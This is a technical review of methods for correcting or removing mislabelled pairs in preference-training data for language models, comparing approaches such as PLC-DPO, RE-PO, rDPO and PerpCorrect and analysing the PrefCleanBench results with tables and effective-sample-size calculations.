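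In a re-run with Qwen 7B, RE-PO did worse than plain DPO on six of the seven tests, a very different result from the one in its own paper. For that paper, Cao and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, whose margins may be a better guide to which labels are right. The re-run also comes from the developers of a competing method, who used one shared set of training settings.

A wider comparison covers 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, using Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The table gives average win rates against models trained with DPO on the same data.

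| Method | UltraFeedback (21) | Golden HH (15) | Nectar (14) | ORPO-mix (7) | All 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.7 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 60.5 |
| rDPO | 45.4 | 78.9 | 49.2 | 48.1 | 55.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2 | 52.7 | 48.5 | 49.2 | 50.3 |
| RE-PO | 48.0 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| ROPO | 59.6 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 48.9 | 46.7 |

PLC-DPO's average of 60.5% is five points above rDPO's, the next best, but the averages hide large differences between datasets. ROPO nearly matches PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback, and rDPO beats it on Golden HH. PLC-DPO's advantage is that it does well on both. On Nectar and ORPO-mix, which contain comparatively clean labels, it is no better than plain DPO on average. It falls below 50% in eight of the 57 combinations, with a low of 41.2%. (The paper's reference for rDPO is to work on response length, so this baseline may not be the robust loss of the same name.)

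PLC-DPO's win rate also depends on the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged Qwen 7B's answers on Vicuna, the win rate was 61.3% instead of 76.9%. On 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, it was 56.8%, about the same as ROPO's 56.5%.

Neither comparison includes PerpCorrect, and the FA-DPO and RE-PO papers don't test it either. The evidence that PLC-DPO adds little computation is clearer. It reuses probabilities that DPO already calculates, and 110 training steps took 377 seconds, compared with 378 for DPO.

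### Tests with flips and ties

With Qwen 1.5B and 30% of labels flipped at random, PLC-DPO beat a DPO model trained on the unflipped labels in 61.9% of comparisons on Vicuna. ROPO beat the same DPO model in 56.9% and RE-PO in 38.8%. On Nectar and ORPO-mix, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from almost nothing with clean labels to about 20 points at 30% noise. At that noise level, ROPO was within three points of PLC-DPO.

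Reversing labels seems to help more than reducing their influence. Averaged over four tests with Qwen 1.5B, the full method had a 59.0% win rate against DPO, compared with 53.4% for a version that only down-weighted uncertain pairs and 51.6% for one without the flip state. These were the tests where the full method showed the clearest trend, and they exclude the two where it lost to DPO.

The routing weights are less convincing as a detector of wrong labels. With 20% of labels flipped, the chance that a flipped pair got a higher flip weight than an unflipped one was 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. In a separate test that flipped "hard" pairs, this chance was 0.29 at a 5% flip rate, 0.49 at 20% and 0.59 at 30%. At the 5% rate, flip was the leading state for 26% of all pairs, yet the pairs with injected flips had a lower average flip weight than the rest (0.07 against 0.28).

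The paper doesn't define a hard pair. If it means a pair whose original label tends to differ from the model's preference, flipping the label makes the two match, and PLC-DPO then treats the wrong label as correct. Even if that isn't the explanation, the result is another reason not to test only with random flips.

To test the tie state, the researchers replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of equally scored responses in random order. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% to 68.5%, while RE-PO's rose from 46.8% to 51.6%. The tie state may explain little of PLC-DPO's gain. The average tie weight was 0.094 on the artificial ties and 0.084 on other pairs, while the flip weight differed more, at 0.194 against 0.127. Removing the tie state lowered performance by only 1.4 points in the four-test comparison.

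Human disagreement had a similarly small effect. On MultiPref, the average tie weight was 0.081 when annotators agreed unanimously, 0.090 when they diverged and 0.100 when most called a tie. These averages are in the right order, but even when most annotators called a tie, the method treats most pairs as having a preferred response.

### When a model confirms its own mistakes

All three methods use the model's preferences to decide which labels to trust, then train the model on the result. In the worked example, PLC-DPO lowers the margin further from −0.8, which makes it more likely to reverse the labels of similar pairs later in training. If the original label was right, this reinforces the model's mistake.

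In RE-PO, the feedback loop can involve estimates of annotators' reliability. If the model often contradicts an annotator's labels, RE-PO lowers its estimate of that annotator's reliability. The model then learns less from those labels and may contradict them more. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels. They saw no such failure with their instruction-tuned models, and in controlled tests with a smaller model, RE-PO's reliability estimates closely followed annotators' agreement with GPT-4o.

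PLC-DPO's warm-up and confidence gate delay correction until the margins are somewhat informative, and plain DPO always makes up at least 15% of the loss. The first fifth of training accounts for only 1.9% of the total correction. On data with 20% of pairs flipped, extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training barely changed how well the flip weight identified flipped pairs (from 0.731 to 0.734), so early mistakes probably had little effect on the rest of the run.

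A separate reward model provided an outside check on the flip weight. On 8,000 unflipped pairs, it disagreed with 22.9% of the labels. A pair on which it disagreed had a 78% chance of getting a higher flip weight than one on which it agreed. This is good evidence that PLC-DPO isn't reversing labels arbitrarily. But the reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2, which was also used to judge the main results. If it shares a bias with the trained models, such as favouring long answers, that bias would improve the results of both tests.

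A longer warm-up doesn't protect against a bias in the labels either, because the model would learn the bias more thoroughly before correction began. *PLC-DPO* acknowledges that the margin can mislead when the trained model and its reference share systematic errors. Like ROPO and Dr. DPO, these methods have no clean pairs that could expose such errors. None of the three papers reports having people check a sample of the labels its method reversed or treated as unreliable.

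## Flipping or removing: thirteen cleaning methods on real preference data

Most of the tests so far used labels that researchers had flipped deliberately, so every wrong label had a correct version to restore. Naturally occurring errors may be different. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Samuel Yeh and Sharon Li present PrefCleanBench, a benchmark that tests 13 cleaning methods on these natural errors. They cleaned four public datasets with each method, trained a model on each cleaned version, and compared it with a model trained on the original data.

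### Datasets, training and measurement

The largest dataset, Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, has 160,800 training pairs labelled by crowd workers. PKU-SafeRLHF (72,996 pairs) contains answers to harmful prompts, labelled jointly by people and AI models. UltraFeedback (54,825) has scores from GPT-4, and HelpSteer2 (8,677) has crowd workers' labels. Argilla had already repaired the best-known errors in this version of UltraFeedback when it re-scored the data for its Notus model.

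In the main experiments, Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B on the chosen responses and then with DPO on the pairs, with one pass for each stage. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of the uncleaned baseline on 200 test prompts. The "win-tie rate" counts ties as successes, so a model only as good as the baseline would score above 50% if there were any ties. A reward model that was not used in the cleaning also scored each model's answers. Its average scores can be compared only within a dataset.

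### How the methods find suspect pairs

Five of the detection rules come in two versions, one that removes suspect pairs and one that flips them:

- **Language-model judge.** GPT-4o scores both responses, and a pair is suspect if the rejected response scores higher.
- **Reward gap.** This is the ensemble method from *Secrets of RLHF*, here with eight DPO models trained on the dataset itself. The pairs with the lowest average gaps are suspect.
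- **Unanimous vote.** Six public reward models, trained on other data, must all prefer the rejected response.
- **Majority vote.** At least four of the six must prefer it.
- **Difficulty gap.** Llama 3 8B calculates how much the prompt lowers the perplexity of each response, and the rule compares the two results.

The other three methods only remove data. One applies the difficulty measure to the chosen response alone. The remaining two ignore the responses and keep 6,000 prompts, selected for complexity or variety using tags that a model assigns to each prompt.

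Cleaning the Anthropic data with GPT-4o cost about $350. Voting took under six hours on four H200 GPUs, while the reward-gap method took up to 16 hours because its eight models needed training first.

### Removal usually won

The table shows the average reward for the five rules that have both versions.

| Detection rule | Treatment | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
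| No cleaning | – | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Language-model judge | Remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| | Flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Reward gap | Remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| | Flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| Unanimous vote | Remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| | Flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
| Majority vote | Remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
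| | Flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Difficulty gap | Remove | 5.817 | 3.992 | 7.105 | 6.750 |
| | Flip | 5.327 | 4.065 | 5.228 | 5.496 |

Removal scored higher than flipping in 16 of the 20 comparisons. It beat no cleaning in 13 of 20, while flipping did so in only three, once by 0.005. Removal after a majority vote had the highest reward of all 13 methods on every dataset. Removal won less often against flipping when GPT-4o was the judge, with 14 wins, five losses and one tie.

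The largest difference is on PKU-SafeRLHF, where majority voting scored 8.478 with removal and 3.179 with flipping, compared with 6.318 for no cleaning. Flipping can't fully explain the low score, because removal after a unanimous vote involves no flips and still scored only 3.273. Unanimous voting removes only the most suspect pairs, all of which majority voting also removes, so it is strange that the first method roughly halved the reward while the second raised it. Two other reward models gave the same ranking, so the fault probably lies in the trained models rather than the scoring. Yeh and Li don't explain the result or report repeated training runs that could rule out chance.

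Flipping usually does harm, but the Anthropic dialogues are the main exception. There, flipping after a majority vote scored 7.010, compared with 6.001 for no cleaning, and flipping after a unanimous vote beat both removal and no cleaning.

### Six sources of unreliable labels

Yeh and Li explain the advantage of removal with an earlier study, *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024), which grew into a position paper for ICML 2025. The study compared the Anthropic labels with the preferences of eight public reward models. On 7% of pairs, none of the models matched the label, and on another 19%, between one and three did.

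They then sampled 160 pairs across all levels of agreement. Three annotators judged each pair and explained their choices. Unlike the original crowd workers, they could answer that both responses were good or that both were bad. Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliability from these explanations. The last three columns of the table show how common each source was in three kinds of problem pair.

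| Source | Example | No reward model agrees with the label | Both responses bad | Annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mistake | Asked for date ideas, the chosen response offers to design a board game, while the rejected one suggests dancing or a hike | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Subjective question | One response recommends Legoland in San Diego, the other recommends shopping | 6% | 0% | 28% |
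| Different criteria | One response gives laundry advice, the other asks questions first | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | Annotators see the same fault but differ on how serious it is | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses harmful | Both help the user cheat in an exam | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both responses false or irrelevant | Both wander off topic | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Flipping repairs only plain mistakes. These account for most of the trouble where every reward model rejects the label, but almost none of it elsewhere. If both responses are harmful, swapping the labels trains the model to prefer a different harmful response. The percentages come from small samples that the researchers classified themselves, so they are rough. (The paper later describes the 64% as the share of all human mistakes that fall into the first group. Each column adds up to 100%, so it is instead the share of that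 group's problems that are mistakes.)

PKU-SafeRLHF seems to have an extreme version of this problem. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked 43,452 of its pairs with GPT-4o-mini, which classified 82.2% of the chosen responses as unsafe and only 2.1% of the rejected responses as safe. The labels identify the safer of two responses, and often neither is safe. Flipping could therefore put a safe response in the chosen position in at most 2.1% of these pairs. In the Anthropic data, the same check found only 6.6% of chosen responses unsafe, which is consistent with flipping having worked better there.

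Prompts can also be the problem. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had marked as suspect and 50 that it had kept. Many of the suspect pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Some of the suspect labels were correct, so flipping them made them wrong.

Their explanation of why voting beats a single judge is less convincing. They argue that when both responses are harmful, a single judge has about an even chance of keeping the pair, whereas several reward models will give mixed votes, which makes removal more likely. But if six models each voted at random, at least four would reject the label only 34% of the time. A majority vote would then remove fewer of these pairs than a single judge, and a unanimous vote would remove fewer than 2%. Majority voting may do better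 because the models are more accurate, or because they tend to reject the same bad pairs.

### Matching the treatment to the fault

Yeh and colleagues had already combined flipping and removal on the Anthropic dialogues. Their source-aware cleaning flips labels that none of the eight reward models agree with. In the harmlessness part of the data, it also removes pairs where only one to three models agree with the label, since these often contain two bad responses. It keeps all other pairs, including those with subjective questions.

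Llama 3 8B trained with DPO on the resulting data had an average reward of 7.32, compared with 5.30 on the original data. Flipping every label with fewer than four votes gave a slightly higher reward of 7.40, while removing the same pairs gave 7.14. For labels that no model supported, flipping gave 6.00 and removal 5.49. Flipping therefore did well again on the Anthropic data when several public reward models were used to check the labels. With a single public reward model, GPT-4o, or models trained on the same dataset, removal gave the higher reward.

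Source-aware cleaning had the highest win-tie rate with GPT-4o as judge, 77% on 100 prompts. Reward accuracy also rose from 72% to 83%, but the paper describes each figure as accuracy on the test set of the model's "own" dataset, so the test labels may have become cleaner along with the training labels.

### How accurate does a flip have to be?

Flipping recovers a pair that removal would lose, but a mistaken flip adds a new error. The error bound for rDPO gives a way to weigh the two. It grows with 1/(1 − 2ε) and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so N pairs with noise rate ε are worth roughly

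N × (1 − 2ε)²

clean pairs. This is their effective sample size. For 10,000 pairs with 20% of labels wrong, it is 3,600.

Suppose a detector marks 2,000 of these pairs as suspect, and 60% of those are mislabelled. Flipping them corrects 1,200 labels and makes 800 correct labels wrong, leaving 1,600 wrong labels among 10,000. The effective sample size is then 10,000 × 0.68² = 4,624. Removing them leaves 800 wrong labels among 8,000 pairs, for an effective sample size of 8,000 × 0.8² = 5,120. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of detector accuracy.

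| Share of suspect labels that are wrong | Effective sample size after flipping | Effective sample size after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no better than chance) | 1,296 | 2,880 |
| 40% | 2,704 | 3,920 |
| 60% | 4,624 | 5,120 |
| 70% | 5,776 | 5,780 |
| 80% | 7,056 | 6,480 |
| 90% | 8,464 | 7,220 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 8,000 |

Flipping and removal perform equally well when the detector is about 70% accurate. Below 50%, flipping is worse than leaving the data alone, while removal still helps down to about 34%. A developer who doesn't know how accurate the detector is therefore risks less by removing pairs than by flipping them.

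This also fits the results from Skywork-Reward-V2, where flipping helped reliably only when human-checked labels guided the reward models.

Flipping is harder to justify when some pairs have no better response. Either label is equally good for such a pair, so it counts as half right whether or not it is flipped. If half of the suspect pairs are like this, a detector that is right about 80% of the others has an overall accuracy of only 65%, and removing suspect pairs works better than flipping them.

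*PLC-DPO*, by contrast, argues against filtering because a reversed pair still contains useful information if the model recognises the reversal. The arithmetic supports this only if the model recognises reversals reliably enough.

The best policy may be to flip some pairs and remove others. Adding a few pairs to a dataset increases its effective size only if their labels are accurate enough. If q is the chance that an added label is right and ε is the noise rate in the rest of the data, 2q − 1 must exceed half of 1 − 2ε. With 6% noise in the rest, q must exceed 72%. A pair is therefore worth keeping if its label is more than 72% likely to be right, worth flipping if its label is more than 72% likely to be wrong, and worth removing otherwise.

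PerpCorrect instead flips every pair that is more likely wrong than right. In the earlier worked example, with curves centred at −1 and +1, its threshold of 0.44 gives an effective sample size of about 7,160 per 10,000 pairs. Removing the pairs with a PPLDiff between 0.14 and 0.75 and flipping only those above that range gives about 7,510, even though it discards a tenth of the data. The gain is modest and depends on the fitted curves being accurate.

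All these figures assume random errors and rely on a bound proved for a simplified model. Real detectors tend to mark particular kinds of pair, and removing them could eliminate most of the examples on a rare subject. Flipping keeps those examples but may replace a minority's preference with the majority's.

### A small-scale test from 2026

*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) compares repair with removal on the Anthropic dialogues, using a different kind of detector. The detector shows a language model a similar labelled pair before the pair in question and measures how this changes the probability the model gives to the recorded choice. It repeats this with 15 similar pairs and averages the changes. An unusually large average in either direction suggests that the label conflicts with the labels of similar pairs.

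Scoring all 160,800 pairs took 9.7 GPU-hours on A100s. In an optional second step, Gemini 3.1 Pro compares each suspect pair with the neighbour that contradicts it most and checks whether either label is reversed. It confirmed errors 2.2 times as often among suspect pairs as among random ones.

Even without Gemini's check, retraining with DPO raised reward accuracy by 0.5 to 0.6%, whether the suspect pairs were repaired or removed. The similar gains are unsurprising because the detector selects only 1 to 5% of a dataset. If it marked 3% of the earlier 10,000 pairs and 70% of those were mislabelled, flipping them would raise the effective sample size from 3,600 to about 3,890, and removing them would raise it to about 3,860. Song and colleagues do not remove pairs whose prompts resemble few others in the dataset, to limit the loss of unusual material.

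### Wrong labels in supervised fine-tuning

Yeh and Li used the chosen responses for SFT as well as DPO, so their cleaning affected both stages. When they flipped a pair, SFT trained the model to imitate the originally rejected response. If the flip was a mistake, this was the worse response, and DPO then reinforced it. When they removed a pair, neither response was used in either stage.

In the example with 60% accuracy, 16% of the SFT answers would be the worse of their pair after flipping, compared with 10% after removal. SFT can't offset these errors because it trains on one response at a time, without comparing the pair. If both responses are harmful, the model learns to imitate a harmful answer whichever one is labelled better. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removal may therefore have helped mainly by giving SFT better examples, in which case the results would overstate removal's advantage as a way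 to treat noisy preference labels.

Other experiments kept the stages apart. Kong and colleagues ran SFT on Alpaca, a separate dataset, before testing PerpCorrect. On the Anthropic dialogues, Qu and colleagues used the chosen responses for SFT but flipped labels only in the DPO training data, so their injected errors never reached the SFT model. PrefCleanBench has no run that changes the preference data while keeping the SFT model fixed. Such a run would show whether removal still beats flipping when correction happens between the two stages, as correction does in PerpCorrect.

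PrefCleanBench is nevertheless the more realistic test for developers who take their SFT answers from the preference data. These developers should clean the data before SFT, because correcting labels afterwards is too late to protect the reference model.

### Robust losses on the same data

Yeh and Li also trained Llama 3 8B with seven alternatives to DPO, including rDPO, whose loss allows for wrong labels. The table compares average rewards before and after they removed suspect pairs by majority vote.

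| Training | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| DPO, after removal | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| rDPO, no cleaning | 4.240 | 3.656 | 4.900 | 5.811 |
| rDPO, after removal | 5.390 | 3.789 | 6.036 | 6.155 |

On uncleaned data, rDPO did worse than DPO on all four datasets. Even with data cleaned by removal, rDPO did worse than DPO on uncleaned data. This contradicts the results that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues reported for the Anthropic dialogues, where rDPO beat DPO without added flips. The difference may come from the training settings, such as a poor choice of η, the noise rate that rDPO assumes. Yeh and Li's list of training settings gives no value for η.

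Cleaning helped rDPO about as much as it helped DPO on three of the datasets, and about half as much on PKU-SafeRLHF, so cleaning was still useful with a robust loss. This may be because many of the problem pairs have poor prompts or two bad responses, and rDPO corrects only for reversed labels.

Across all eight training methods, removal by majority vote raised the average reward in 30 of 32 cases. With four other base models and DPO, it did so in 11 of 16. It helped all four models on both the Anthropic and PKU-SafeRLHF data, but helped in only three of eight cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. None of these additional tests included flipping, so the benchmark's evidence for removal over flipping comes only from Llama 3 8B with DPO.

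### Other reasons for caution

For the reward-gap and difficulty-gap rules, Yeh and Li tried treating 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the pairs as suspect and reported the best result for each dataset. This favours both rules over the judge and the voting methods, which had no such setting. The best share also varied from 10 to 40%, so a developer couldn't copy it to a new dataset.

On the Anthropic data, removing 10, 20, 30 and 40% of pairs by reward gap gave rewards of 6.143, 5.931, 6.333 and 6.057. There is no obvious reason for the score to fall, rise and fall again, so differences of a few tenths may be due to chance. If so, most of the UltraFeedback results are too close to tell apart.

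Part of the benefit of removal may also come from training for less time. Selecting 6,000 complex prompts leaves less than 4% of the Anthropic data and involves no check of the labels, yet it raised the reward from 6.001 to 6.720. With one pass through the data, this cuts DPO from about 2,500 updates to about 94. The benchmark doesn't include a control that removes the same number of pairs at random, which would show how much of the gain comes from choosing which pairs to remove.

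Voting's success also depends on the committee. Three of the six reward models share the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as their base model, so their votes aren't fully independent. The approach comes from Yeh's earlier work, and no outside group has repeated its comparison with flipping on these datasets.

Yeh and Li cite PerpCorrect but don't test it. The most similar method in their benchmark is the difficulty gap, which also compares perplexities but uses Llama 3 8B without first aligning it on clean pairs. Kong and colleagues found that a model without this alignment can't separate correct labels from wrong ones.

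The difficulty gap also appears to select different pairs. It divides each response's perplexity given the prompt by its perplexity without the prompt, then subtracts the rejected response's ratio from the chosen response's. Suppose both responses have a perplexity of 8 without the prompt, and the prompt lowers it to 4 for the chosen response and 6 for the rejected one. The gap is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. Under PerpCorrect, the chosen response's lower perplexity would count as evidence that the label is right. The benchmark removes or flips the pairs with the smallest gaps. If "smallest" means most negative, these are the pairs PerpCorrect would rate as most likely to be labelled correctly. If it means closest to zero, they are the pairs for which perplexity is least informative. The poor results for flipping by difficulty gap are therefore no evidence against PerpCorrect.
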